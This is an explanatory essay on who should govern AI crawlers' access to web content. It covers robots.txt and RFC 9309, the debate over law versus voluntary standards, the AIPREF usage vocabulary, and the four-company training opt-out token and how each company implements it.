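# Technical measures or law: who should govern how AI crawlers access web content

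## How web crawling works and what AI changed

A web crawler is a program that automatically fetches web pages in large numbers. Search engines have used crawlers since the early 1990s to build their indexes, and archives and researchers run them too. AI companies are now among the heaviest users, fetching pages to train their models and to answer users' questions. Many site owners object. Some want to keep AI companies out, some want payment, and some would allow one use of their pages but not another. Standards engineers, sellers of blocking tools, courts and legislatures have all offered ways to settle who may take what, but there is no agreement on which of them should decide.

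### What a crawler does

A crawler starts from an address it already has, such as the front page of a small site that publishes hiking trail reviews and depends on income from the advertisements beside them. It requests the page much as a browser would, stores the text, and then does the same for every page linked from it. It continues until it has copied every review, without anyone having seen an advertisement.

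Each request normally carries a User-Agent header, a line of text that names the software making the request. A program can send the name of an ordinary browser or of another company's crawler, so a careful site owner looks for other evidence. Google lists three ways to recognise its crawlers: the header, the IP address (the numerical network address) from which the request came, and the hostname registered for that address. The IP address and hostname are much harder to fake than the header.

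### robots.txt

The owner of the trail site can address crawlers through a public text file, robots.txt, at the top level of the site. Three lines are enough:

```
User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /
Allow: /about/
```

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, uses the crawler GPTBot to collect training material. `Disallow: /` covers every address on the site, since every path begins with a slash, and `Allow: /about/` exempts the pages that describe the site and its owner. Both rules match those pages. *Robots Exclusion Protocol* (Koster, Illyes and colleagues), the current standard for robots.txt files, resolves such conflicts by applying the rule that matches more of the address. GPTBot may therefore fetch the "about" pages but none of the reviews.

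This file sets no rules for Googlebot, Google's main crawler, or for a crawler that a company launches next month. An owner can add a group of rules under an asterisk, which applies to every crawler without a group of its own. Otherwise, unnamed crawlers may fetch everything. But an owner who uses the asterisk group to block them also turns away new crawlers that might have been welcome. A missing file counts as permission too, although a crawler that gets a server error when it requests the file must treat the whole site as off limits.

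Martijn Koster, a Dutch software engineer, proposed the robot exclusion scheme on 25 February 1994 in a message to a mailing list of web developers. Koster (1994), in *Important*, called it "a partial solution to problems caused by robots" and asked readers not to reopen the argument over whether robots were good or bad, which he did not expect anyone to resolve. By 30 June most crawler developers had agreed on a text. The Web Robots Pages' *A Standard for Robot Exclusion* (1994) records that robots had annoyed site owners by swamping servers with rapid-fire requests, fetching the same files repeatedly, and triggering scripts with side effects, such as voting. None of these complaints concerned what a crawler's operator did with a page afterwards.

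The scheme had no official status for a quarter of a century, and Google's *Formalizing the Robots Exclusion Protocol Specification* (2019) acknowledged that developers interpreted it in slightly different ways. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an open body that writes many of the internet's technical standards, published it as RFC 9309 in September 2022. Koster wrote the document with three Google employees.

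Compliance with robots.txt remained voluntary after standardisation. The 1994 text describes the scheme as "not enforced by anybody". In RFC 9309, Koster and colleagues write that crawlers "are requested to honor" the rules, which "are not a form of access authorization". The standard's many capitalised MUSTs define how a program has to behave to conform, but no one is obliged to run a conforming program. eWeek's *No Bots Allowed!* compared the file to a "no entry" sign in an open doorway. RFC 9309 advises owners who need real control to use something like a password, since listing a private directory in robots.txt mostly reveals its location.

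### Content in exchange for visitors

Robots.txt worked tolerably well for decades even though compliance was voluntary. In *Crawlers, adversaries, and exclusions*, written for a workshop on AI and crawling, Hardie (2024) argues that it worked mainly because each side had an interest in the other's success. Ted Hardie ran NASA's webmasters' working group in the mid-1990s. A trail site needed hikers to visit, and a search engine needed pages worth listing. Someone searching for a lakeside walk saw a title and a line or two of a trail review, clicked, and arrived at a page with advertisements. The site paid to serve the crawler and got an audience in return.

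Relations between site owners and crawler operators were sometimes adversarial. Early site owners tried to attract searches by filling their pages' descriptive tags with unrelated words, and search engines responded by ignoring the tags and indexing the pages themselves. Owners could also block a misbehaving crawler's IP addresses or feed it garbage, and an operator whose crawler accessed confidential material might draw a regulator's attention. Hardie thinks the voluntary approach lasted partly because of these sanctions, so its long survival is weak evidence that courtesy alone would have been enough.

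### Search, training and grounding

AI companies want the same pages for other purposes, and the trail site's review of a ridge path can now end up in three places.

In search, the operator stores the review in an index and shows a link to it when a query matches. In training, the operator uses the text to produce or adjust an AI model. Each passage slightly changes the model's numerical parameters, and the model then runs without retrieving the page. If the owner later deletes the review or adds a line to robots.txt, the finished model doesn't change. In grounding, the system retrieves text when a user asks a question. For example, when a hiker asks a chatbot whether the ridge path is passable in November, the system retrieves the review and bases its answer on it, perhaps with a link. The retrieved copy may come from a live visit to the site or from an index that a crawler built weeks earlier.

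Definitions of these categories vary. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for more than a fifth of web domains and sells tools for controlling crawlers, sorts AI traffic into search, agent and training. In *Your site, your rules*, Lee and Becker define search for Cloudflare's customers as any collecting or indexing of content to answer questions about it later, whether with a list of links or a paragraph of prose. "Agent" covers live visits on a person's behalf. Grounding falls partly under search and partly under agent, so a site owner who allows "search" in this sense also allows some grounding.

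Training is the most common declared purpose of AI crawling, but retrieval is growing faster. SEOmator, a vendor of search-optimisation tools, compiled its *GEO Data Report, October 2026* (2026) from Cloudflare's traffic data. The report puts training at 43.8% of AI crawlers' requests in October 2026, almost exactly its share in January. The share for search and answer retrieval rose from 2.6% to 11.6% over the same period. Another 3.9% of requests were for pages that an assistant opened in response to a user's prompt. Most of the remainder came from crawlers with more than one purpose.

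### Why the exchange broke down

A search engine sends readers to the pages it indexes. A generative model writes new text, and Hardie points out that this text does not lead readers back to its sources and sometimes replaces work that the original author would have sold. A hiker who learns from a chatbot that a ridge path ices over in November has no need to visit the trail site that published the information, but the site still pays to serve the crawler. According to Hardie, site owners are now on the defensive, whereas in the 1990s search engines had to defend themselves against site owners' tricks.

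Cloudflare tries to measure the imbalance by dividing the pages a company's crawlers fetch by the visitors its products send back. SEOmator calculated from that data that Google fetched 3.8 pages per visitor in October 2026, while Perplexity, an AI search service, fetched 4,049.

These ratios are rough. PPC Land's *crawl to referral ratio*, an explainer from the advertising trade press, notes that Cloudflare counts a visitor only if the browser passes along the address of the page where the click happened. Clicks in many phone apps don't include that address, so the published figure is best read as an upper bound. OpenAI's ratio more than doubled in October, to 782, just as ChatGPT's links stopped passing the address, yet visits from ChatGPT to SEOmator's website rose by 48% that month. The ratio also combines all of a company's crawlers, including training crawlers, which don't supply pages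 of links and so can't send visitors to websites. Still, to match Google, Perplexity would have to send about a thousand visitors for every one that Cloudflare counts, and missing addresses are unlikely to explain a gap that large.

The ratios can also improve quickly. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, crawled 47,778 pages for every visitor it referred in January 2026 and 484 in October. SEOmator attributes the fall to Claude's answers, which had begun sending people to the sites they cite. Grounding can restore part of the old exchange if answers include links and people follow them, but training gives readers no link to click.

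### The mixed-purpose crawler

If the owner of the trail site wants to accept search but refuse training, this is easy with Anthropic. PPC Land's *cloudflare blocks opaque ai crawlers from sites that disallow training* (2026) describes the company's three separate crawlers, ClaudeBot, Claude-SearchBot and Claude-User. The owner can disallow ClaudeBot, which gathers training material, and leave the other two alone.

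Google is a harder case because Googlebot is a mixed-purpose crawler, meaning that the pages it collects serve both search and AI products. Lee and Becker put Apple's Applebot and Microsoft's BingBot in the same class, but Googlebot matters most to site owners. Google's *Changelog* for its crawling documentation confirms that one crawling infrastructure serves Search, Shopping, News, Gemini (Google's family of AI models) and other products. If the trail site blocks Googlebot, it loses its place in Google's results. A site that lives on advertising can hardly afford that, since Google supplied 91% of all the referrals that Cloudflare counted in October 2026.

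Site owners can refuse to let Google use their pages to improve Gemini by adding an entry to robots.txt for Google-Extended, a name that no crawler uses to identify itself. Googlebot still fetches the pages. Google says that refusing does not affect a site's inclusion or ranking in Search, in a statement quoted in Search Engine Roundtable's *Google-Extended Bot (Token) Does Not Affect Google Search* (2024). Owners have to trust Google to honor the refusal, because Googlebot's visits look the same in their server records either way. Google did not introduce a separate control for AI summaries on its results pages until June 2026, and that control applies to a whole site at once.

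Cloudflare's main complaint against Google is that it uses a single crawler for both search and AI. Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear, in *Content Independence Day, one year on*, claim that this gives Google access to about twice as much information as leading AI companies have. They do not show how they calculated that figure, and they work for Cloudflare, which sells the remedy. Even without the figure, they are right that a site owner cannot tell whether a given visit from such a crawler was for search or AI. In September 2026, Cloudflare announced a shared model with Apple, Google and Microsoft that lets sites stay in search while disallowing training (Cloudflare, *Have it both ways*, 2026).

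### Signals, barriers and legal rules

The trail site's owner can use three kinds of measure, and much of the argument over AI crawling arises because people expect one kind to do what another does.

A preference signal is a machine-readable statement of how a site wants its content used. Examples include the three-line file above and an entry for Google-Extended. Newer signals state permitted uses directly. A signal is easy to publish, but crawlers can ignore it. *Robots.txt Is Having a Moment* (Hingle and Knodel, 2025) reviewed the proposals then under discussion and found that nearly all of them dealt with how to express preferences and left enforcement to future policy and regulation.

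A technical barrier stops the request from succeeding. The owner can have the server refuse any request from GPTBot, or put the reviews behind a login or a paywall. This works whether or not OpenAI agrees, provided the server can recognise the crawler. But once a permitted search crawler has copied a review, or another site has reprinted it, the barrier can't control how that copy is used.

A legal rule can attach consequences to using a page as well as to fetching it. Enforcing the rule requires someone to bring a claim, evidence of what happened, and a court with authority over the defendant. The law can also make a signal binding or forbid people to get around a barrier, and countries differ considerably in how far they do either.

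Most of the law in dispute is copyright, which gives an author the exclusive right to copy and publish their original work, so others need permission. On the trail site, it protects the wording of the reviews and the photographs, but not the fact that the ridge path is nine kilometres long. Crawling raises copyright questions because it involves copying. An exception is a rule that allows a particular use without permission, such as quoting a sentence to criticise it. Fair use, a defence in United States law, also allows some uses without permission, but it has no fixed list of them. A court weighs the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much the user took, and the effect on the market for the original.

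An opt-out rule allows a use unless the owner refuses, while an opt-in rule forbids it unless the owner agrees. RFC 9309 is opt-out, since a crawler may fetch any page that no rule tells it to avoid, but this technical convention doesn't determine whether silence counts as permission in law. Hardie would have the law assume that permission is absent unless someone has granted it, and he concedes that this runs against the interests of almost everyone who builds generative models from public data. The trail site's file names only GPTBot. If an opt-out rule governs training and the file counts as a refusal, every AI company except OpenAI may train on the reviews. Under an opt-in rule, no AI company may train on them without the owner's agreement, whether or not the owner has written a file.

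## The argument that access is a political question

Hardie wanted the absence of a marking to count as refusal, but he did not think engineers could make it so. He called the treatment of unmarked content "probably ultimately a question for legislators or the courts". Robin Berjon, who had considered the problem while at The New York Times, came to a similar view in *The Context of Scraping Control* (2024), a paper for the same workshop: "Technology alone will not solve this problem."

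The Internet Architecture Board (IAB), which considers the internet's long-term direction alongside the IETF's engineering work, held its workshop on AI-CONTROL in Washington on 19 and 20 September 2024. It published the proceedings in May 2026 as RFC 9969, *Report from the IAB Workshop on AI-CONTROL*. In it, Nottingham and Krishnan (2026) write that legal uncertainty and the built-in limits of opt-out rules restrict how well any technical solution can work. One participant said that "robots.txt is broken and we broke it". The report does not name speakers or claim a consensus, so readers cannot tell how many participants agreed.

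Neither Hardie nor Berjon lays the case out step by step. In full it has four premises:

1. A preference signal has no force of its own.
2. Technical barriers have force, but they are blunt.
3. Deciding what a signal means, and what silence means, divides value between publishers, AI companies and the public, and engineers have no mandate to do that.
4. Courts, legislatures and regulators settled the terms for search engines, along with robots.txt.

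On this view, law and policy should decide who may use web content, and protocols should carry out the decision. In the system Berjon describes, publishers would state in machine-readable form which purposes they accept, such as indexing that sends them traffic, and which they refuse, such as generative AI. Regulation would enforce those statements and require collections of crawled pages, such as the public archive Common Crawl, to pass them on. It would also name the purposes that publishers may not refuse, perhaps research, and settle whether withdrawing consent affects copies already taken.

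Because the conclusion is about what should happen, it also depends on the assumption that people affected by a rule ought to have a say in it through institutions they can hold to account. Someone who favours whichever arrangement produces the best AI models could accept all four premises and still reject the conclusion.

### 1. Signals have no force of their own

RFC 9309 acknowledges that the rules in robots.txt are requests. Authors Alliance's *Anticircumvention Law is Not the Right Solution to Webscraping* (2026) reports that a United States judge compared the file to a "keep off the grass" sign on an open lawn. Workshop participants complained most about having no way to monitor whether developers comply. Some doubted that stating a preference was enough without a way to enforce or at least audit it.

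But even a request that nobody can enforce matters if the four largest search and AI providers act on it. On 30 October 2026, Kevin Kelley of Anthropic submitted a draft to the IETF, *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal*, that would let a site tell all crawlers, in a few lines of robots.txt, not to use its content for AI training. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced that they would support it by 2027. Cooper (2026), in *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means*, points out that the draft has no official status at the IETF but may still become the usual way to refuse training.

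The source of that force is harder to identify. Cooper traces the IETF's work on AI preferences partly to the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The code's signatories, who include most of the largest American and European model developers, commit to follow machine-readable preferences. OpenAI told the 2024 workshop that the EU's AI Act had increased interest in opt-outs. The companies made their October announcements voluntarily, but with European law in mind.

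The best test would be how often operators honour a site's refusal when they have no legal duty to do so and want nothing else from the site. If they honour refusals about as often as the code's signatories do, the premise is false in practice, even if it is true in theory.

### 2. Barriers have force but are blunt

If the trail site blocks a mixed-purpose crawler to keep its reviews out of training, it also loses search visitors. Workshop participants expected "collateral damage" of this kind, and several feared that blocks and paywalls would end in "locking down the Web". Blocking can also hurt people who have nothing to do with training. Techdirt's *We're Walling Off The Open Internet To Stop AI* gives the example of visually impaired people who rely on software to read websites for them. Doty, Null and Knodel, in *Position paper for IAB Workshop on AI-CONTROL*, make a similar point about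 researchers, who want to crawl for scientific and public-interest purposes without getting caught up in disputes over AI.

This may be a fault of today's tools rather than of all barriers. An IETF working group called Web Bot Auth is developing ways for crawlers to prove their identity cryptographically. The trail site could then admit an archive and a new search engine while refusing everyone else, which would address much of the complaint. But the barrier would still sort requests by sender rather than purpose, so it would not help with mixed-purpose crawlers.

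Better identification could also make the web more closed, as Noble (2026) warns in *The Free and Open Web Is Under Attack at the IETF*, written on behalf of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group. If sites can reliably recognise crawlers, they can restrict access to an approved list and charge for a place on it, and archivists, researchers and start-ups may be unable to pay. If sites that refuse AI training still admit archives and small search engines as authentication spreads, that will be evidence that barriers are less blunt than the premise implies.

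### 3. Engineers have no mandate to divide the value

Choices that look technical can move a great deal of money. Mark Nottingham, a standards engineer who attended the workshop from Cloudflare, discusses several in *Considerations for AI Opt-Out* (2024), including the stage at which a refusal applies. If it applies only to future crawling, companies can keep using the copies they already hold, whereas a refusal that applies when a company builds a model covers those copies too. If 90% of sites refused under the stricter version, Nottingham writes, it would be difficult to build a new model legally in Europe, and society would have to choose between copyright interests and the development of language models.

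Where the signal is placed also affects who gets to decide. A site has one robots.txt file, which the site's administrator writes. Meta, which develops AI models itself, therefore decides whether AI companies may use the photographs that people post on Facebook. Putting the preference inside each photograph would give the choice back to the photographer, but workshop participants noted that software routinely strips such information to make files smaller or protect privacy.

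The rule for content with no stated preference matters most, because most content has none. Nottingham and Krishnan report that an opt-out rule favours developers in this case, because they may use any page that carries no refusal, including one written before its author had heard of language models.

Engineers at the workshop were wary of making such decisions. Thomson and Eggert (2024), in *Expressing preferences for data use*, are thankful that the balance between competing interests is not a matter for technical standards. They see their task as writing down whatever the political process resolves in a form that software can act on. The preferences in *Short Usage Strings for AI* (2025), an early proposal to the IETF, do not apply where a statute explicitly allows or forbids a use.

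Nottingham's other work gives the best reason to doubt the premise. *Technical Standards Bodies are Regulators* (2023) places the IETF and its peers alongside agencies such as the US Federal Trade Commission, and on this view their decisions have always had winners and losers. *The Power of 'No' in Internet Standards* (Nottingham, 2026) argues that an open process also acts as a check, because it subjects a powerful company's proposal to scrutiny from competitors, technical experts, civil society and sometimes governments. Legislatures, like standards bodies, lack a mandate from some of the people their rules affect, since a rule made in Brussels affects site owners in Brazil who had no vote there.

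Whether scrutiny amounts to a mandate depends on who takes part. The 2024 workshop was invitation-only, and its 42 named attendees included people from Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, from the BBC, the Financial Times and News Corp, and from the EFF. One came from a British government department, and another government official was not named. No attendee gave a writers' or artists' union as an affiliation. IETF working groups are open to anyone, so the workshop list is evidence of who shaped the agenda, not of who made the later decisions. Some interests would be hard to represent in any case. For example, a hiker named in a trail review has a privacy interest of the kind that Solove and Hartzog defend in *The Great Scrape*, but only the site's owner writes the robots.txt file.

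### 4. Law helped to settle the terms for search

The last premise is historical, and the workshop papers support it less firmly than they support the others. Hardie lists three laws that a misbehaving crawler might have broken: the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation and the California Consumer Privacy Act. The European regulation took effect in 2018 and the Californian law in 2020, so neither can explain why robots.txt worked in 1999, although Europe had older data protection rules.

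Berjon offers a different explanation based on competition. While several search engines competed, a publisher could use robots.txt to exclude one that took too much. The publisher lost a little traffic, but the search engine's results got worse, more so if other publishers also excluded it, and its users could switch to a competitor. Once Google dominated search, the threat of exclusion stopped working, because a publisher that excluded Google lost its livelihood. Berjon says Google then did more with publishers' content and sent them less traffic. The paper gives examples, such as answer boxes without links, but no traffic figures.

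Others report the same dependence. Digital Content Next, a trade body for publishers, says that no publisher has dared to exclude Google. Cloudflare's *Google's AI advantage* finds that almost no website disallows Googlebot completely. Both organisations want Google restrained, but their accounts are consistent with the referral figures.

If Berjon is right, the conclusion could hold today even if the fourth premise is wrong about the past, because law would now have to do what competition used to do. To decide between the two explanations, one would have to check whether search engines adopted this conduct before or after courts and regulators acted.

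Publishers have tried before to set the terms by themselves, and failed. In *AI Scraping and the Open Web*, law professor James Grimmelmann recalls that a group of them proposed the Automated Content Access Protocol in 2006. It would have let sites attach conditions to the use of their content, much as newer AI signals do, but it never won wide adoption. Grimmelmann thinks the new proposals have more industry support and momentum, so he does not assume they will fail too.

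### The case for standards and market pressure

The rival view starts from the same history, in which robots.txt governed relations between search engines and millions of sites for decades with very little law behind it. Crawler developers agreed on the scheme about four months after Koster proposed it, and a site in Nairobi could use the same file as one in Oslo. Site owners who didn't like the result could change their own file the same afternoon.

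Law is slow by comparison. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and in May 2026 the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) still described whether AI training is fair use in the United States as an open and highly contested question. Law is also national, and Thomson and Eggert observe that the companies competing to build the best models are based in countries with different rules. Interest groups can also capture the law, since a large publisher and a large AI company can afford lobbyists and the owner of the trail site cannot. If the result is a bad statute, it is much harder to remove than a bad convention.

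Another merit of voluntary standards, on this view, is that people adopt them only if they work. Nottingham worries that governments might steer a standard and then make it mandatory, "short circuiting the proving function of voluntary standards". The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a think tank that wants training to count broadly as fair use, takes a similar position. FAI's *Welcome, All Web Crawlers* (2025) argues that hard technical and policy questions need answers before anyone writes opt-outs into law, and would let people's differing preferences guide the technical solutions in the meantime.

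The point about speed is strong, but it depends on the interests involved. Gahnberg (2024), in *AI-Control*, discusses standards as answers to two kinds of problem, coordination and collaboration. In a coordination problem, such as choosing which side of the road to drive on, nobody gains by breaking the agreed rule. In a collaboration problem, each party does best by breaking the rule while the others keep it. Robots.txt for search was close to pure coordination. Training looks more like collaboration, since a developer that ignores refusals gets data that rivals who respect them do not. The success of robots.txt in 1994 is therefore a poor guide to what happens when developers benefit from breaking the rule. It is uncertain how much they benefit, since one AI vendor told the workshop that "there are plenty of tokens available" for training even if many sites opt out.

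Technical standards can be captured too, not just legislatures. Thomson and Eggert warn that if companies' own opt-out methods compete to become the standard, the winner may be decided by market power rather than quality. Kelley's draft is an example of this risk, since it has an entry for refusing training but none for refusing search. Cooper finds this notable because the two companies that supply nearly the whole search market have promised to support the draft.

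### Keeping crawling free of both

Some of the most determined opponents of new signals do not want law to govern access either. The EFF accepts that AI crawlers can overload websites and would welcome standards that help with this. It opposes preference signals against AI use because they would help sites block lawful crawling and "could potentially become legally binding in some jurisdictions". In its view, site owners would gain a veto over investigative journalism, web archives and accessibility tools.

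Brewster Kahle, the founder of the Internet Archive, had raised the same two objections a year earlier on the IETF's mailing list about AI control. In *prevent robots.txt entries from becoming law*, a message of 18 July 2025, Kahle (2025) asked the group not to add any AI terms to robots.txt, arguing that a standard vocabulary would invite legislators to adopt it. He recalled decades of fighting off attempts to make robots.txt law in the United States. His main evidence against giving the file legal force was a story about the Library of Congress, whose robots.txt rules kept crawlers out of a section of its website that held public domain material. This was not the Library's policy, but a deputy librarian who wanted the rule removed could not get anyone to do it. Kahle said that technical staff often add such rules to deal with a temporary problem and then forget them.

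Both Kahle and the EFF accept the argument's first premise, that a signal has no force of its own, and they want to keep it that way. But their position is still political. The EFF defends a right to access the internet "in any legal way", which presupposes that the law permits crawling public pages. Authors Alliance makes this explicit, arguing that if a robots.txt file could dictate what is allowed, website owners would control the public's right to use facts and to make fair use of works. This is an argument about how the law should divide value, and it favors a larger share for the public.

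The law professor Patricia Bellia identified a difficulty with this position in the *New York University Law Review* in 2004, when the dispute was about crawlers that copied competitors' data. Most scholars then opposed giving site owners a legal right to exclude crawlers because they thought it would threaten productive uses of the internet. Bellia replied that they had overlooked technical blocking. Owners without a legal remedy can still put up logins and paywalls, and if many do, weak legal rights could produce a more closed web than moderate ones. Berjon's proposal to protect certain purposes by law, regardless of a site's preferences, would address part of the EFF's concern, but it requires the kind of legislation that Kahle distrusts.

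### A perfect signal without law

If every crawler obeyed every signal, but no law defined what the signals mean, the owner of the trail site could publish "no training", and from then on no company would train on the reviews it fetched there. The owner would not need a lawyer or a blocking service. This would be enough for many sites, which counts against the claim that protocols achieve nothing without law.

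Other problems would remain even if every crawler obeyed the signals. If a hiking forum reprinted the ridge path review without a signal, developers could take it from there. If a chatbot retrieved the review to answer a question, somebody would still have to decide whether "no training" covers that use. The IETF's working group on AI preferences was still debating this category of use in November 2026. The Library of Congress's forgotten rule would shut out every archive in the world, because no crawler would disobey it. The people who write the definitions would gain power, and they would govern the web without having been elected or appointed to do so.

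Developers could not honour some preferences even if they wanted to. Nottingham and Krishnan explain that a model cannot set aside part of its training data when it performs a particular task. If a site allows training but adds "no military uses", a developer must either leave the site out or build a separate model that military customers cannot use. Three independent conditions could require eight models, and ten could require 1,024. In practice, fine distinctions would be reduced to yes or no, and someone would have to decide whether to treat an unworkable condition as permission or refusal.

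Such obedience is also doubtful without law. The IETF tried something similar in GEOPRIV, a project that attached rules about permitted use to people's location data. It produced several standards but failed. Thomson and Eggert suggest it may have failed because engineers built the mechanism without any legal basis for setting and respecting the rules. One failed project is weak evidence, but it is the closest the idea has come to a real trial.

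### A consent law without a signal

If a country forbade training on any page without its owner's express agreement, and there were no machine-readable way to give or refuse it, an owner who wanted to refuse could simply do nothing. The reprinted review would be less of a worry, because the developer would need permission for that copy too. Hardie prefers opt-in partly because a developer found to have used someone's work would have to produce evidence of consent. The owner would still have to discover the use first, which Thomson and Eggert expect to be difficult.

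To get permission, a developer has to find each owner, write to them, and record the answer. At ten minutes per site, a million sites would take one person more than 80 working years. FAI notes that no central database records who owns what, so finding the right person could by itself take more than ten minutes. Developers would sign contracts with a few large publishers and ignore the trail site, even if its owner would gladly agree.

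Berjon saw signs of such a market in 2024, when Reddit's robots.txt disallowed all crawlers but only Google kept indexing the site, presumably under a deal. If only one company can afford to pay every large publisher, smaller search and AI companies lose access, and the publishers are unlikely to get a competitive price. A law that formally protected owners could still leave most of them without a buyer.

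The legislature could try to fix this by requiring developers to accept "machine-readable" consent. *Machine Readability* (2026), a draft submitted to the IETF, notes that legislation often uses this term but rarely defines it precisely. Someone would still have to specify the format, and most of the people qualified to do so would be the engineers who had asked the legislature to decide.

Neither case settles whether the political decision has to come before the technical mechanism. Thomson and Eggert argue that the mechanism can come first and may even help the debate by opening up new options. The risk is that a provisional choice becomes permanent. In 1994, a missing robots.txt file meant that crawlers were welcome, which worked well when the crawlers belonged to search engines. It still means that 32 years later, even for crawlers collecting training data.

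## What a machine-readable refusal can say

Under the 1994 robots.txt scheme, a site owner can tell a crawler whether it may fetch a page but cannot set conditions on how the copy is used. *Google's Illyes* (Southern, 2026) reports that Google made the same point in an October 2026 video, saying that robots.txt covers crawling and that use of the content is a separate matter.

Site owners who care how their content is used have to infer a crawler's purpose from its name. For OpenAI, the usual approach is to disallow GPTBot and allow OAI-SearchBot, which serves ChatGPT's search. A Japanese guide for site owners, AI観測ラボ's *robots.txtで「AI学習に使わないで」と伝えられる？* (2026), sets this out in four lines. The approach fails when a crawler has mixed purposes or the owner doesn't know the crawler's name.

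The alternative is to name the purpose and address everyone. AIPREF, a working group that the IETF chartered in January 2025, is writing a standard for this. Its signals name uses rather than technologies. The IETF explains that search engines use AI at many stages of their work, whatever they finally show the user, so a site that refused "AI" as such would be refusing search too. One of the group's two main drafts defines the uses, and the other specifies where an owner writes a preference about them. Neither is a finished standard, and members still dispute parts of the wording.

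### Three uses

The vocabulary began as a proposal from Open Future, a European digital-policy organisation, and the working group adopted it in May 2025, according to Open Future's *Divergent Mechanisms Elusive Vocabularies* (2026). The September 2026 version of *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* (Keller and Thomson, 2026) defines three categories, each with a short label.

AI training, labelled `train-ai`, is "using an asset to modify the learned parameters of a generative AI model". An asset is any file or stream of data, such as an article or a photograph. Models used only to classify, rank or score things do not count as generative, so a company could train a spam filter on the trail site's reviews without it counting as AI training.

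AI use, labelled `ai-use`, means giving an asset to a generative model as input, unless the user supplied it directly. This covers most grounding, but not a hiker pasting the trail review into a chatbot and asking for a summary. The group has not decided whether it applies when the hiker pastes only a link.

The `search` label covers applications whose main purpose is to select assets and send users to them. Each result has to link to where the engine found the asset, and any excerpt has to help the user judge whether the result is relevant. Translating an excerpt or reading it aloud is still search, but writing a summary is not. An AI summary at the top of a results page therefore falls under `ai-use`, even if it has links.

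The search category also overrides the other two. A site that allows search also allows the processing inside the search engine, which can include training AI models, provided those models and their output serve only search as defined. A news site that writes `search=y, train-ai=n` therefore lets a search engine train a language model on its articles to interpret queries, but the company could not use that model to write answers.

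### Yes, no and unstated

The statement `search=y, train-ai=n` allows search and disallows AI training. It has no entry for `ai-use`, so the preference for that category is "unknown". Under the draft, whoever receives the statement decides how to treat an unknown preference. One developer may treat it as permission and another as refusal, and both conform to the vocabulary.

Typing errors also leave preferences unexpressed. Software accepts only `y` and `n`, so `train-ai=no` leaves the preference unknown. A capital letter in a label, as in `Train-AI=n`, makes the whole statement unreadable, so every other preference on the line is lost too. *Defining Machine Readability for Usage Preferences and Policy Expression* (Vaughan, 2026) lists parseability and interpretability among the properties that an expression needs before software can reliably act on it. An owner's statement can lack both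 without the owner knowing, because nothing sends back an error.

One asset can also carry several statements, perhaps from different people. For each category, a single "no" makes the result "no". If there is no "no", a single "yes" makes it "yes", and otherwise the preference stays unknown. If a newspaper allows training in its robots.txt but a photograph contains a mark refusing it, a developer who reads both should leave the photograph out. A contract that explicitly permits the use would normally override these statements, so a newspaper can refuse publicly and still sell a licence to one company.

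### Where the statement goes

Illyes and Thomson (2026), in *Associating AI Usage Preferences with Content in HTTP*, describe two places for a statement. The first is a header, a line that the server sends along with the content it returns:

```
Content-Usage: train-ai=n
```

The header applies to the content of that one response, so a site can give a photograph a different preference from the article around it. The owner can also add the same line to a group of rules in robots.txt, with or without a path. If several lines match an address, the crawler applies the one with the longest matching path, as it does for `Allow` and `Disallow`.

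Fetching and use then become separate steps. `Allow` and `Disallow` determine whether a crawler may fetch a page, and `Content-Usage` applies only to pages it may fetch. A disallowed page has no usage preference, so blocking it in robots.txt does not tell developers not to train on a copy they get some other way.

A refusal in the asterisk group doesn't apply to a crawler that has its own group elsewhere in the file. Owners who already have long files therefore have to repeat the line in every group, which brings back much of the list-keeping that purpose-based signals were supposed to end.

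### The shared training opt-out

`Content-Usage` is also a new kind of line, and existing software was not built for it. Google's parser drops lines it does not recognise, as Sasson (2026) notes in *Google, Microsoft and OpenAI will honour one AI training opt-out*. Kelley's draft of 30 October 2026 avoids both difficulties by leaving the grammar of robots.txt alone. The owner writes an ordinary group and puts the name of a purpose where a crawler's name would go:

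```
User-agent: __usage_ai-training
Disallow: /
```

Kelley calls the name a policy token. It uses AIPREF's definition of training, and the rules under it express a preference about use that applies to every crawler. Kessler (2026) explains in *One robots.txt line, four AI companies* that the double underscore is there because some existing programs match crawler names loosely, and no real crawler is likely to have a name like that.

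A training crawler that respects the token can still request every page, because `Disallow` in this group does not mean "do not fetch", and the site still pays to serve those requests. Cooper sees the main advantage in deployment, since many existing crawlers could start reading the group sooner than a new kind of line.

A group under an asterisk never matches the token, because the asterisk stands for crawlers and the token stands for a purpose. If it did match, millions of old rules would take on a meaning nobody intended. An owner who wrote `Allow: /` for all crawlers in 2009, with search engines in mind, would be treated as having agreed to AI training. But this also means that an owner who now blocks every crawler has expressed no preference about training. Kelley told the working group's mailing list that the same is true of every robots.txt file published so far.

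### What the four companies promised

Of the four companies that promised to support the draft, only Microsoft named a starting day, 1 February 2027; Google intends to start in early 2027, OpenAI aims for "the coming months", and Anthropic has started work but gives no date (Rijo, 2026, *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out*). None had switched on support by early November.

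The four have promised to read the same group, but they attach different consequences to it. Google will treat a site that refuses training through the token as if it had disallowed Google-Extended, unless the site's file already mentions Google-Extended, according to a post by Google's John Mueller quoted in Schwartz's *Google Also Adopts New AI Training Control* (2026). PPC Land's *Google reacts to UK order with a Search Console AI opt-out toggle* points out that Google-Extended also covers grounding in the Gemini apps and in Vertex AI, Google's platform for business developers. A site that writes "no training" therefore also drops out of Gemini's grounded answers and loses any visitors they send.

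Kessler suggests that a site in this position add a group explicitly allowing Google-Extended, since Google lets the specific rule override the general one. That would restore grounding, but it would apparently also permit training, because Google-Extended controls both uses. Sasson found nothing in Google's documentation that lets a site refuse training and keep grounding.

Microsoft will treat the token as a refusal of training only, and it is adding a separate grounding preference that owners set page by page. The default is to allow grounding. *Microsoft Bing Separates AI Training From AI Search Grounding With New Controls* (Schwartz, 2026) describes a middle setting that keeps a page available to Microsoft's own AI products, such as Copilot, but withholds it from the grounding service that Microsoft sells to other businesses. None of these settings affects a page's ranking in Bing.

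An owner can also set Microsoft's training preference for a single page, and that setting overrides robots.txt. Under AIPREF's default for conflicting preferences, by contrast, any refusal prevails. If a newspaper refuses training in robots.txt but allows it in a tag on one page, Microsoft may train on that page, while a developer that applied AIPREF's default to both statements would not.
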